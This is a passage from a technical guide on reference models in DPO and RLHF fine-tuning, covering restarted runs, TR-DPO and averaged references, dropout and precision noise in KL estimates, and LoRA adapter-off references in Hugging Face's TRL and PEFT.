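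The reload can also change the reference's numerical precision. When given a model object, Hui-design's constructor rejects user-supplied loading options and passes on only the choice of attention code. A policy loaded at 16 bits may therefore be compared with a reference loaded at the library's default precision.

Copying the model in memory is safer only if that model is the intended anchor, which it may not be after an interruption.

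### Restarted runs

When Hugging Face's DPO trainer takes its reference from the policy's starting state, it cannot tell whether that state is an SFT model or the middle of an earlier DPO run. Two restarts that look alike therefore differ:

```python
# The reference is the SFT model; the policy continues from step 500
trainer = DPOTrainer(model="sft-model", train_dataset=data)
trainer.train(resume_from_checkpoint="out/checkpoint-500")

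# The reference is the policy at step 500
trainer = DPOTrainer(model="out/checkpoint-500", train_dataset=data)
trainer.train()
```

The first version builds the reference from the SFT model, then loads the saved policy along with the optimiser and scheduler states. The second version loses those states and uses the checkpoint as the reference. Passing the SFT model as `ref_model` would correct the reference in the second version, but the optimiser would still start afresh.

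Each restart of the second kind allows the policy to spend the penalty again. If every run reaches its optimum, the formula for π* applies repeatedly, and after k runs the policy is

π_k(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(k · r(x,y)/β)

This is the optimum for a single run with β/k. With β = 1 and an original reference that gives B a probability of 0.1:

| Run | Reference's probability of B | Policy's probability of B at the end | Logged KL at the end | KL from the original reference |
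|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

The log of the third run doesn't show that the policy has moved so far. Adding the three logged values doesn't give the distance either, because KL divergences don't add in this way. Most interrupted runs stop well before their optimum, so the drift per restart is usually smaller than in the table, but a job that a cluster interrupts ten times can still drift a good deal.

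DPO behaves similarly. Each restart sets the loss back to 0.693 and gives every pair its full weight again. With the three-in-four dataset, the first complete run correctly brings the gap to 11, and a second raises it to 22.

### TR-DPO

Some methods move the reference on purpose. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, proposed doing so for DPO and two related losses, under the name trust region, or TR, methods. TR-DPO comes with two update rules. The soft update runs at every optimiser step:

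π_ref ← α · π_θ + (1 − α) · π_ref

The hard update copies the policy outright every τ steps:

π_ref ← π_θ

The formulas are written in terms of policies, but the code averages or copies their weights. It treats the result as a constant, so no gradients update the reference. With α = 0, the soft rule reduces to ordinary DPO.

The aim of moving the reference is to counter overoptimisation, the decline in quality as a policy moves too far from its reference. In DPO, the probability of both responses in a pair usually falls, which must push probability towards responses outside the dataset. The curvature of the loss contains the factor σ(m)·σ(−m), where m is the pair's margin, and this factor falls from 0.25 at m = 0 to 0.018 at m = 4. Gorbatovski and colleagues hypothesise that once the margin is large, the flat loss makes it hard to reverse the fall in the preferred response's probability,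 and that moving the reference restores some curvature by bringing m back towards zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) argues more simply that the penalty against a fixed reference grows as the policy improves, until it dominates the loss and prevents further gains.

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the methods on a small artificial decision problem with 100 random seeds. Ordinary DPO moved probability onto sequences outside the dataset, and both forms of TR-DPO reduced this. On dialogue and summarisation with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the soft update did best with α between 0.5 and 0.6, and the hard update improved significantly on DPO for both tasks at τ = 512. At the same divergence from the original SFT model, the TR methods also scored higher than DPO on qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. GPT-4 models judged these comparisons, so the results depend on their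 preferences.

The best soft setting, an update with α = 0.6 at every step, comes close to the shared-weights error. If the policy moves at a steady rate, the reference stays only two-thirds of a step behind it, so the log-ratios stay near zero and the gradient weight near β/2, their values when the models share weights. The reported gains suggest that DPO with hardly any anchor can still do well on such benchmarks, at least for runs of that length, so a good benchmark score is weak evidence that a reference is correct.

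In TRL, the option `sync_ref_model=True` turns this kind of updating on. Hugging Face's rule mixes the weights as in the soft update but does so only every `ref_model_sync_steps` steps, with defaults of α = 0.6 and 512 steps. These values match the ones that did well separately in the two TR-DPO variants, but together they produce a much older reference:

| Rule | Distance behind a steadily moving policy |
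|---|---|
| Soft update, α = 0.6, every step | About 0.7 steps |
| Hard update, every 512 steps | 0 to 512 steps |
| TRL's defaults, α = 0.6, every 512 steps | About 341 to 853 steps |

An experimenter who reports only "TR-DPO with α = 0.6" therefore omits the most important number. The lags in the first and last rows differ by a factor of at least 500.

TRL synchronises the reference model through a callback, which is code that the trainer runs at set points. An earlier edition of Hugging Face's *Callbacks* lists it as `SyncRefModelCallback`. The callback writes directly to the reference's weights, so freezing the reference does not interfere with it. TRL rejects the option when adapter training has no standalone reference, because there is no second set of weights to update, and when log-probabilities are computed in advance.

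### Averaged references

Another design uses a corrected average of the policy's past weights. Block and Zhang (2025), in *EMA Without the Lag*, developed it to stabilise fine-tuning with small batches. An exponential moving average (EMA) smooths out noise in the weights but trails behind training, and their bias-corrected version, BEMA, adds back part of the distance travelled. In the formulas below, θ₀ is the starting point, θ_t the policy at step t, and θ′_t the averaged model:

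EMA_t = (1 − b_t) · EMA_(t−1) + b_t · θ_t

θ′_t = EMA_t + a_t · (θ_t − θ₀)

a_t = (ρ + γt)^(−η) and b_t = (ρ + γt)^(−κ)

Hugging Face's *BEMA for Reference Model* describes an experimental DPO trainer that can use θ′_t as the reference, refreshing it every 400 steps. With the defaults ρ = 10, γ = 1, η = 0.2 and κ = 0.5, a_t is 0.30 and b_t is 0.05 at step 400. The first refresh therefore moves the reference about 35% of the way from the starting weights to the current policy.

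Block and Zhang tested BEMA as a way to produce a better final model, where lag is a defect. In a reference model, lag keeps the penalty from vanishing, so their results do not show that BEMA makes a good reference.

Following the manual's advice on turning off the correction could also move the reference slightly past the policy. The experimental page recommends setting η (`bias_power`) to 0, but by the formula on the same page, that makes a_t equal to 1 at every step, the largest correction possible. At step 400 the reference would land at 105% of the distance to the policy. A later edition of Hugging Face's *Callbacks* corrects the advice, explaining that 0 keeps the correction at its maximum and a large value such as 8 makes it fade out. The standard callback on that page has no option for updating a reference.

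### Periodic resets

Reinforcement learning pipelines often replace the reference model between rounds. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter model in three rounds, each with new preference data and new reward models. Each round's reference was a frozen copy of the policy that round started from, so the first round used the SFT model and the second used the model produced by the first.

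Mechanically, this is a restart from a saved checkpoint, so the algebra for restarted runs applies, except that the reward also changes between rounds. But the paper identifies the reference for each round, so readers know that β = 0.1 limits movement within each round, not from the SFT model.

An experimenter can make the opposite mistake and keep the reference fixed when the published method resets it. In the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, the member who checked the loss noted that DeepSeek's original GRPO algorithm periodically sets the reference equal to the policy, while the KL in the user's TRL log kept rising without a reset. If that reading is right, using TRL's default behaviour with the paper's β keeps the policy closer to its starting point than the paper's procedure would.

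### Recording the schedule

A planned moving reference follows a rule that can be written down before the run, giving the starting checkpoint, the interval, the mixing coefficient and the steps at which updates occur. An accidental one may follow an equally simple rule, as the trainable DPO reference does, but that rule isn't in the configuration. The log should also show that the planned schedule was followed, which standard metrics don't show directly. Hugging Face's DPO trainer records the policy's log-probabilities and the log-ratios multiplied by β, but has no separate entry for the reference.

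A script can check whether the reference changes by periodically scoring one fixed batch under it and saving the result. With synchronisation at TRL's default interval, the scores should stay constant for 512 steps and then jump. If the optimiser were also training the reference, the scores would drift between jumps.

Each resume is worth logging separately because it may change the reference model. The DPO trainer's manual lists the model, optimiser and scheduler states among the things that `resume_from_checkpoint` restores, but not the reference model. Unless the script itself saves a synchronised reference, a run resumed at step 5,000 may compare the policy with the SFT model again until the next reference update, even though the configuration file has not changed.

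## Dropout and numerical differences in the forward pass

A separate, frozen reference model with the right weights can still produce different outputs from an identical policy. The log-ratio compares the outputs of two forward passes, which also depend on dropout, arithmetic precision, and any temperature that divides the logits (the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities).

### Training mode and evaluation mode

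Every PyTorch module has a `training` flag. Calling `train()` on a model turns the flag on for the model and its submodules, and `eval()` turns it off. While the flag is on, a dropout layer with rate p zeroes each value with probability p and divides the rest by 1 − p, which keeps the average unchanged. In a reply to the PyTorch forum thread *Dropout in LSTM during eval mode*, a user ran a small recurrent network twice on the same input. With a dropout rate of 0.5, the outputs differed by up to 0.15 in training mode and matched exactly in evaluation mode.

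Dropout adds more noise to the log-probabilities of unlikely tokens than to those of likely ones. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and the gap between their logits is the sum of ten inputs of 0.2 each. At a dropout rate of 0.1, the gap still averages 2 but has a standard deviation of 0.21. The log-probability of the likelier token (probability 0.88) then varies by about 0.025 from pass to pass, while the other token's varies by about 0.19.

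Dropout can also stay on during sampling, because `torch.no_grad()` does not disable it. PyTorch warns in the manual for TorchRL, its reinforcement learning library, that data collectors sample without gradients but leave dropout on unless the user puts the policy in evaluation mode.

Whether a separate reference has this problem depends on how the script made it. According to a reply in a Hugging Face forum thread, `from_pretrained` returns a model in evaluation mode, so a second load from disk is safe by default. A deep copy inherits the flag:

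```python
policy.train()
ref = copy.deepcopy(policy)       # also in training mode
with torch.no_grad():
    first = ref(**batch).logits
    second = ref(**batch).logits  # differs from first if dropout is above 0
ref.eval()                        # later passes agree
```

If a wrapper holds both models as attributes, like the `Pair` class in the previous section, calling `pair.train()` at the start of a training step undoes the last line and puts the reference back in training mode.

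Many current models don't use dropout by default. In Hugging Face's model library, GPT-2 and T5 have a default dropout rate of 0.1, but Llama, Mistral and Qwen3 have only an attention dropout setting, which defaults to 0. According to the source code of Oumi, an open-source training library, developers do not normally use dropout when training large language models. A checkpoint's configuration file can override these defaults, so the file is worth checking.

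### Adapter-off references

An adapter-off reference is the policy's own network, so it runs in whatever mode the policy is in. PyTorch's *disable_adapter* describes how torchtune, a fine-tuning library, switches adapters off: it sets a `disabled` flag on each adapter module and resets it afterwards. That flag is separate from `training`. If the trainer scores the reference in the middle of a training step, the base network's dropout stays on unless the code changes the mode itself:

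```python
was_training = policy.training
policy.eval()
with torch.no_grad(), policy.disable_adapter():
    ref_logits = policy(**batch).logits
policy.train(was_training)
```

This makes the reference deterministic but leaves dropout on in the policy's pass, so the log-ratio is still noisy. Setting every dropout rate to 0 removes dropout noise from both passes.

LoRA adapters can also have their own dropout, which matters even when the base model has none. It acts on the input to A, the first of the adapter's two matrices. Switching the adapter off for the reference pass also removes this dropout, but the policy pass keeps it. Because B, the second matrix, starts at zero, d is exactly 0 at step 0. The dropout noise appears only as B grows, so a comparison at step 0 would miss it.

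### Precision and attention kernels

Two forward passes over the same weights agree exactly only if they round in the same places. BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training, keeps eight significant binary digits, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. As a result, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Different attention kernels, the GPU routines that compute attention, add numbers in different orders, so using a different kernel for one model can shift its log-probabilities. The shift is normally much smaller than in this example because kernels usually keep running totals in a more precise format.

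Changes in batching seem to have little effect on DPO. In *Tülu 3*, an openly documented recipe for post-training Llama 3.1 models, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) saved memory by computing the reference model's log-probabilities in advance and scoring preferred and rejected responses in separate passes instead of one. The training losses were nearly identical to those of the usual method.

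Library defaults can cause the policy and reference to differ in precision. According to Hugging Face, TRL's DPO trainer loads the policy at 32 bits if the user passes it by name. Since version 5 of the Transformers library, `from_pretrained` has instead taken the precision from the model's configuration. A script that passes the policy by name but loads the reference with `from_pretrained` may therefore compare a 32-bit model with a 16-bit one. TRL's mixed-precision setting, which is on by default, should narrow the gap by running most matrix multiplications in BF16, but it does not cover every operation.

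The GRPO trainer in Hugging Face's TRL (*grpo_trainer.py*) can optionally run the output head, the layer that produces the logits, in 32-bit precision. It applies this option to the policy and to any separate reference model. A custom trainer that converted only the policy's head would introduce a precision mismatch between the two models.

*Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (Dirhoussi, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how large such differences can be, though for a different pair of models, the policy inside the trainer and the copy of it that generates responses. At each step of a 100-step run with Qwen3-0.6B, they scored the same tokens under the same weights at 32 bits and in BF16. The log-probabilities differed by 0.076 per token on average, with a standard deviation of 0.149. When both passes used BF16, the difference was exactly zero.

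The difference varied with the token and the stage of training. Log-probabilities above −5 differed by about 0.02, and those below −20 by 0.5 to 1. A policy rarely samples tokens that unlikely, but they can appear more often in DPO, which scores responses that other models or people may have written. In a more detailed run, the standard deviation rose from 0.043 at step 0 to 0.244 at step 50. The lower figure is probably the better guide for a reference and policy that start from the same checkpoint.

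Rounding differences are usually repeatable, unlike dropout. The same tokens give much the same error on every pass, so averaging several passes does not remove it. (Merging an adapter into the base weights also causes rounding, but there the weights themselves change.)

### Temperature on one side only

Sampling code can divide a model's logits by a temperature T before the softmax. Values below 1 make likely tokens more likely. Training code often applies the same division when it scores the response, so that the log-probabilities match the distribution that produced the tokens. The scoring function of Dirhoussi and colleagues does this. The code must then also divide the reference model's logits by T.

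Suppose both models give two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the code applies T = 0.7 to the policy alone. The policy's probabilities become 0.958 and 0.042, and the measured KL is 0.024 per token, or about 12 nats over 500 such tokens. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms.)

This error has a consistent direction, so the KL penalty pushes the policy to compensate for it. The penalty reaches zero when the policy at T = 0.7 matches the reference at T = 1. At that point, the policy's probability for the first token at T = 1 has fallen from 0.9 to 0.82. The penalty therefore flattens the policy's distribution even if every response gets the same reward.

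According to Hugging Face, TRL's GRPO trainer has a default temperature of 1, so dividing by the temperature has no effect by default. A custom trainer with this bug would work correctly until someone changed the temperature.

### How noise raises the measured KL

Suppose the policy and reference have identical weights, dropout is on in both passes, and the log-ratio d for each token is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation s = 0.1. k1 averages 0. For k3, the average of exp(−d) under a normal distribution is exp(s²/2), so

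E[k3] = exp(s²/2) − 1 + 0 = exp(0.005) − 1 ≈ 0.005

For small d, k3 is close to d²/2, so positive and negative errors both raise it. The resulting floor of 0.005 per token adds up to 2.5 nats over a 500-token response, although the true divergence is zero. This floor is about ten times the KL in the healthy GRPO run from the forum thread discussed earlier, so it would hide the real changes in that run's KL. Dirhoussi and colleagues measured standard deviations of 0.043 at the start and 0.149 over the first run, for which the same formula gives 0.5 and 5.6 nats per 500 tokens. These figures are rough because real errors have more extreme values than a normal distribution.

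k1 averages 0 only when both passes are equally noisy. If the code samples responses with dropout off and then scores them with dropout in one pass, that pass gives them a lower log-probability on average. With the same standard deviation of 0.1, the totals over 500 tokens are:

| Dropout is on in | Average k1 | Average k3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both passes | 0 | 2.5 |
| The reference pass only | 2.5 | 2.5 |
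| The policy pass only | −2.5 | 2.5 |

The effect on training depends on where the KL term is. With k3 in the loss, the factor 1 − exp(−d) varies in sign, so the extra gradients mostly cancel and the main problem is an inaccurate KL value in the log. With k3 in the reward, the floor acts as a length penalty. At β = 0.05, it subtracts 0.125 from the reward for a 500-token response and 0.25 for a 1,000-token response. If k1 is in the reward and only the policy pass has dropout, longer responses receive a bonus of the same size.

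For DPO at β = 0.1, with two 500-token responses and independent noise of 0.1 per token in the log-ratios, the scaled margin has a standard deviation of 0.32 before training begins. The average loss starts at about 0.706 instead of 0.693. Most pairs get a gradient weight between 0.042 and 0.058 instead of the correct 0.050.

With an adaptive KL controller, the floor can change the objective itself. The usual controller multiplies β by 1 + 0.1·e after each batch, where e is the relative difference between the measured KL and the target, limited to ±0.2. If the target is 2 nats and the floor is 2.5, β grows by 2% per batch and doubles every 35 batches, even if the policy has not moved. Pulling the policy back to the reference does not lower the floor, but shortening responses does, and at 400 tokens the measured KL falls to the target. With a target of 6 nats, only about 3.5 nats would remain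 for real movement of the policy.

A controller that measures k1 avoids this floor when both passes use dropout. If only the policy pass uses it, the measured KL starts at −2.5, so a target of 6 lets it rise by about 8.5 nats.

### Why Tülu 3 set dropout to zero

Lambert and colleagues set dropout to 0 when training both the reward model and the RL policy. One reason was to make the policy and reference log-probabilities deterministic, which gives a more accurate KL estimate. They describe this as an implementation detail adapted from earlier PPO work. Llama models have no dropout by default, so the setting may have changed nothing in their own policy runs.

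Their other reason concerns only the policy. PPO scores each response after sampling it and again during learning, then divides each token's new probability by its old one. This ratio should be 1 before the first update. PPO drops a token's gradient if the ratio is above 1.2 when the advantage (how much better the outcome was than expected) is positive, or below 0.8 when the advantage is negative. Lambert and colleagues warn that if dropout makes the two scores differ drastically, PPO could clip every ratio and leave no gradient.

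Moderate noise would remove far fewer gradients. If the log of the ratio has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, about 3% of tokens with positive advantage and 1% of those with negative advantage lose their gradient before any update. Even very large noise removes only about half of the gradients if it is symmetric, because only one of the two clipping limits applies to each token.

### TRL's `disable_dropout` option

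TRL's DPO trainer has long turned dropout off by default. Hugging Face's 2024 manual for version 0.7.10 lists `disable_dropout=True` for both the policy and the reference model, and the manual from the time of version 1.10.0 has the same default.

TRL's GRPO trainer has the opposite default, `disable_dropout=False`, according to its documentation from around version 1.6.0. Hugging Face notes there that disabling dropout is useful with a reference model because it keeps the same input from producing different log-probabilities. Other defaults reduce the risk. β is 0, so TRL loads no reference model. The trainer also makes one update per batch and divides each token's probability by a detached copy of itself, so the ratio is exactly 1 even with dropout on. A user who sets β above 0 should also set `disable_dropout=True`, unless every dropout rate is already 0. The trainer applies this option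 after adding any adapter, so it should also disable the adapter's dropout.

Turning off dropout layers may not remove all dropout. PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.training._model_util* shows a function that loops over the model's modules and sets the rate to 0 in every `nn.Dropout` layer. This loop would miss dropout that a model calls as a plain function with a rate stored elsewhere.

In *T5 models have non-deterministic outputs even after disabling dropout*, jiaweihuang reports calling TRL's function for disabling dropout and still seeing T5's logits vary between passes in training mode. Someone who replied could not reproduce the problem, but their test script never called `train()`, so it only tested evaluation mode. The thread ended without a confirmed cause. T5's attention code in Hugging Face's library has used the function form of dropout, which may explain the variation.

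Oumi's own function instead looks for dropout rates in the model's configuration and sets them to 0. This also disables dropout applied through function calls, if the script changes the configuration before building the model.

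## Switching off a LoRA adapter to recover the reference

Switching off the LoRA adapter gives a reference model without keeping a second full model in memory, but that reference uses only the weights under the adapter, which may not include the results of SFT.

### How the adapter comes off

LoRA replaces a weight matrix W₀ with

W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A

Here r is the adapter's rank and α is a constant that scales its output. They are unrelated to the reward r and the mixing coefficient α in earlier formulas. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W₀ holds 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many.

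During training, the layer computes W₀h + (α/r)·B(Ah) for an input h and never merges the product BA into W₀. Switching the adapter off skips the second term, so the layer returns W₀h exactly.

The policy and the adapter-off reference agree at the start only if the product BA starts at zero, as it does in the standard set-up, where B is zero. Hugging Face also describes MiCA, a variant that sets A to zero instead and freezes B, so BA still starts at zero. The PiSSA variant builds A and B from the largest components of W₀, so their product is not zero, and it subtracts that product from the frozen weights to keep the model's output unchanged. Switching a PiSSA adapter off therefore leaves the starting model without those components, so a run that needs a reference should use another initialisation or a separate reference model.

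### One step with a context manager

PEFT, Hugging Face's library for adapters, provides a `disable_adapter()` method for this purpose. Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* describes it as a way to run the base model. A DPO step that uses it looks like this, with `score` standing for the code that adds up a response's token log-probabilities:

```python
with torch.no_grad(), model.disable_adapter():
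    ref_logps = score(model, batch)      # W0 only

logps = score(model, batch)              # W0 + (alpha/r) * B @ A
loss = dpo_loss(logps, ref_logps, beta=0.1)
loss.backward()                          # gradients for A and B
optimiser.step()
```

PEFT switches off the adapter term in every adapted layer when the code enters the `with` block, and switches it back on when the code leaves. Inside the block, the model scores the batch without tracking gradients. After the block, it scores the same batch again, this time tracking gradients. The optimiser changes only A and B, so the next reference pass will use the same W₀.

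Hugging Face's source code for a PEFT model with several adapters restores them in a `finally` clause, which Python runs even if the reference pass fails. Without that clause, a script that caught an out-of-memory error during that pass and continued would keep running the policy without its adapter.

In custom code, if the programmer leaves out `disable_adapter()`, the reference pass uses the current policy, and the run has the shared-weights error described earlier. If the policy pass is inside the block along with the reference pass, both use W₀ and d is also 0. This second mistake stops the run at `loss.backward()`, because `no_grad()` then covers both passes and the loss has no gradient.

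For the 7-billion-parameter model, switching off the adapter saves the 14 GB of memory a separate reference would need, but each step still takes two forward passes to score the batch.

### When the adapter already holds the SFT results

Many experimenters also use LoRA for SFT. The result of SFT is then a small adapter file, and the obvious next step is to load that file and continue training the same adapter with DPO or reinforcement learning. Write B_s and A_s for the adapter's values at the end of SFT. The weights that matter are:

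- policy at step 0: W₀ + (α/r) · B_s · A_s
- intended reference: W₀ + (α/r) · B_s · A_s
- adapter-off reference: W₀

If SFT and RL train the same adapter, switching it off removes the SFT updates along with the RL updates. The policy starts from the SFT model, but the code compares it with the raw base model, so the KL penalty pulls it towards a model that was never trained to answer questions.

The log-ratio shows the error before the first update. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of France and the response is "Paris", a full stop and the marker that ends a response:

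| Token | Probability, base model | Probability, SFT model | Log-ratio, adapter off | Log-ratio, intended reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Full stop | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0 |
| End marker | 0.02 | 0.60 | 3.40 | 0 |
| Whole response | | | 4.61 | 0 |

Most of the total comes from the end marker, because a base model is unlikely to stop after one short sentence. k3 sums to 2.81 over the same tokens.

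At later steps the measured log-ratio splits into two parts:

log π_θ − log π_base = (log π_θ − log π_SFT) + (log π_SFT − log π_base)

The first bracket is the log-ratio the experimenter wants. The second compares two fixed checkpoints, so for a given response it doesn't change during training.

In DPO, this constant can hide in the averages. Suppose SFT raised the log-probability of one pair's preferred response by 30 and of its rejected response by 22, and did the reverse for another pair. At β = 0.1, the first batch would give:

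| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Average | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β × log-ratio, preferred response | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 0 |
| β × log-ratio, rejected response | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Margin | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss | 0.371 | 1.171 | 0.771 | 0.693 |

The scaled log-ratios of the individual responses, which TRL's DPO trainer logs as `rewards/chosen` and `rewards/rejected`, reveal the error. The average margin is exactly right, and the average loss is only a little high. The first logged values usually cover several steps, so a correct run may show small nonzero log-ratios, but it should not show 2.6.

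In *Exploring DPO's Implicit Reward*, Shamima tests whether DPO's scaled log-ratio, used as a reward model, ranks new responses as well as a conventionally trained reward model. Shamima fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B with a rank-16 adapter, merged that adapter into the weights, and trained a second adapter on top with DPO. On the model card for the research checkpoints, which were trained with TRL 0.15.2, Shamima warns that the reference must be the merged checkpoint. Loading the base model with its SFT adapter and letting TRL switch the adapter off would make the raw base model the reference and "silently" change every reward in the study.

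In this project the log-ratio is both part of the loss and the result being measured. With the raw base model as the reference, each score would include β times the change SFT had made to the response's log-probability, and the untrained policy could already rank pairs better or worse than chance. Shamima also started the ordinary reward model from the merged checkpoint so that neither method had a head start. The card includes no run with the wrong reference, so it is evidence of how TRL 0.15.2 behaves but not of how much the wrong reference would affect the results.

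If an experimenter wants to penalise distance from the pretrained model, switching off the SFT adapter gives the right reference, and a nonzero log-ratio at step 0 is correct.

### Three remedies

Hugging Face's 2024 manual for TRL 0.7.10 gives three ways to run DPO on a model already trained by SFT with LoRA or QLoRA. QLoRA is a form of LoRA that stores the frozen base weights at about 4 bits each and trains the adapter at higher precision, according to Hugging Face's *PEFT Integration*.

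#### Load two full models

The first remedy creates two instances of the model and loads the SFT adapter into both. According to the manual, this works but is very inefficient. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it takes another 14 GB of memory. Loading the reference at 8 bits, which Hugging Face suggests to save memory, would cut this to about 7 GB, but the reference's weights would then be rounded differently from the policy's, with the effects described in the previous section.

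It is easy to load the second instance from the base model's name and forget the adapter, which makes the reference the raw base model again while still using the memory of a second full model. A subtler mistake is to confuse two similar PEFT functions. `PeftModel.from_pretrained()` loads a trained adapter, while `get_peft_model()` creates a new one. Hugging Face lists using the second to load a trained adapter as a common error. A new adapter starts with B at zero, so an "SFT" reference built this way would behave exactly like the base model. If the script loads the policy the same way, both models are the raw base model. The log-ratio at step 0 is then 0, and the experimenter could run all of DPO without noticing that SFT is missing.

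The current manual lists `ref_model` as an ordinary Transformers model, whereas the policy may have an adapter. A user who follows the manual will need to merge the SFT adapter into the reference model before passing it as `ref_model`.

#### Merge the adapter, then add a new one

The second remedy adds the SFT adapter to the base weights permanently:

W₁ = W₀ + (α/r) · B_s · A_s

A new adapter then goes on top of W₁, with its own B initialized to zero. Switching it off recovers W₁, which is the SFT model, so the adapter-off reference is correct and needs no extra memory. In PEFT, `merge_and_unload()` performs the merge. Shamima's checkpoints use this arrangement.

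With QLoRA, merging can reduce quality because SFT fitted the adapter to the rounded 4-bit weights, not the original ones. According to the 2024 manual, merging it into the original weights in the standard way lowers performance by 1–2% and seems to produce more empty responses. The manual names no benchmark for this figure, so it is best read as a practitioner's estimate. The recommended method is to quantise the base weights first, merge the adapter into those, and convert the result to 16 bits. The manual credits this method to Tim Dettmers, QLoRA's lead developer.

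The merged model takes 14 GB, whereas the 4-bit base took about 3.5 GB. To use QLoRA again for DPO, the user has to quantise the merged model, which rounds the weights a second time. The policy and the reference both start from this quantised model, so the log-ratio at step 0 is 0 even if the merge has made the model worse. The user could detect that only by testing the merged model's answers.

Users can also load the new adapter onto the wrong weights after training. The adapter stores only the change from W₁, so loading it onto W₀ gives a model without SFT. Shamima's card guards against this by describing the DPO adapter as "over" the merged checkpoint.

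The PPO example in Hugging Face's *PEFT Integration* can lead to a related mistake. It uses one base model with several adapters to compute the policy's outputs, the reference's outputs and the reward, a setup the manual calls experimental. SFT is the first of its three stages, but the PPO code loads `huggyllama/llama-7b`, the raw LLaMA model, and adds a new adapter. Anyone who ran SFT with LoRA and then copied this code would start both the policy and the reference from the raw model. The base has to be the merged SFT model, and the reward adapter has to be trained on that same base.

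#### Load the adapter twice

The third remedy keeps one base network and loads the SFT adapter into it under two names. The script trains one copy and leaves the other alone. In TRL 0.7.10 it looked roughly like this:

```python
model = PeftModel.from_pretrained(
    base, "sft-adapter", adapter_name="train", is_trainable=True
)
model.load_adapter("sft-adapter", adapter_name="reference")

trainer = DPOTrainer(
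    model=model,
    model_adapter_name="train",
    ref_adapter_name="reference",
    ...
)
```

For the reference pass, the trainer switches from one adapter to the other instead of switching adapters off:

policy: W₀ + (α/r) · B_θ · A_θ

reference: W₀ + (α/r) · B_s · A_s

This remedy needs extra memory for one adapter. A rank-16 adapter on all the attention and feed-forward matrices of Llama 2 7B has about 40 million parameters. Recent versions of PEFT promote adapter weights to 32 bits where appropriate, and at that precision the adapter takes up about 160 MB. Both passes use the same quantised base weights, so the remedy also avoids the merging problem with QLoRA.

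This method depends on the adapter names, however. `ref_adapter_name` defaults to `None`, so if the user loads both adapters but omits that argument, the trainer switches the adapters off and uses the raw base model as the reference. If both arguments name the same adapter, the reference is the policy itself and d stays at 0. The same thing can happen in a custom loop, because PEFT does not activate a newly loaded adapter automatically. The script has to call `set_adapter("reference")` before the reference pass and `set_adapter("train")` after it. If it omits the first call, it scores the policy twice. If it omits the second, both passes use the reference adapter, and the policy's adapter receives no gradient.

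| Remedy | Extra memory, 7 billion parameters | Mistake | Resulting reference | Log-ratio at step 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two full models | 14 GB at 16 bits | Second model lacks the SFT adapter | Raw base model | Nonzero |
| Merge, then new adapter | None at 16 bits | No merge, old adapter trained further | Raw base model | Nonzero |
| Merge, then new adapter | None at 16 bits | New adapter placed on the unmerged base | Raw base model, as is the policy | 0 |
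| Adapter loaded twice | About 0.16 GB | Reference name left out | Raw base model | Nonzero |
| Adapter loaded twice | About 0.16 GB | Same name given twice | The current policy | 0 |

Computing the reference's log-probabilities in advance does not fix this error by itself. If the SFT adapter is off during that computation, the stored values come from the base model rather than the SFT model.

### What TRL does with an existing adapter

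TRL's behaviour depends on its version and on one argument. Hugging Face's *IterativeTrainer, NEFTune and major bugfixes for DPOTrainer and Distributed Training*, the release notes for TRL 0.7.3, lists a change that merges an initial adapter "if trainer has a peft_config". `peft_config` holds the settings for a new adapter. From that version, these two calls gave different references:

```python
# Merges the SFT adapter and adds a new one: the reference is the SFT model
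DPOTrainer(model=sft_model_with_adapter, peft_config=LoraConfig(), ...)

# Trains the SFT adapter further: the reference is the raw base model
DPOTrainer(model=sft_model_with_adapter, ...)
```

The first call applied the second remedy automatically. The second call looks correct, but it matches the case Shamima warns of in version 0.15.2.

A Hugging Face forum thread, *Proper Adapter Loading for SFT and DPO*, shows how hard this was for users to see. A user had fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat with an adapter and wanted to run DPO on the result. The user's code loaded the model from the adapter's address and then loaded the same adapter on top. The user asked about the size of the saved file and the order in which to load the adapters afterwards. The post leaves out the call to the trainer, which would determine whether the reference included the first round of fine-tuning, and the reply doesn't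 mention the reference.

In *Ref_model in DPOTrainer*, another forum thread, a user with an adapter on Mistral 7B Instruct found that making an explicit reference copy froze the notebook, while `ref_model=None` ran smoothly. The user assumed that the trainer would make its own copy. The manual at the time encouraged this assumption with its statement that the trainer would "create a reference model with the same architecture". But the trainer made no copy for a model with an adapter, which may well be why the notebook stopped freezing.

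According to Hugging Face's manual as of TRL 1.10.0 (August 2026), the default reference is the policy's starting state. To continue training an existing adapter, the same page instructs users to load it with `is_trainable=True` and pass the model without `peft_config`, as in its example with an adapter for Qwen3-4B. For the documented default to hold in that example, the reference must include the adapter's starting values, which switching the adapter off would remove. Keeping a frozen second copy of the adapter would be enough, but the manual does not describe how TRL constructs the reference in this case.

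If the trainer does what the manual says, the change must have come after 0.15.2. It plausibly came in version 0.29, which reworked the DPO trainer and removed `ref_adapter_name`. The removal would make sense if the trainer had begun to keep the starting adapter by itself, but the removal alone doesn't prove this.

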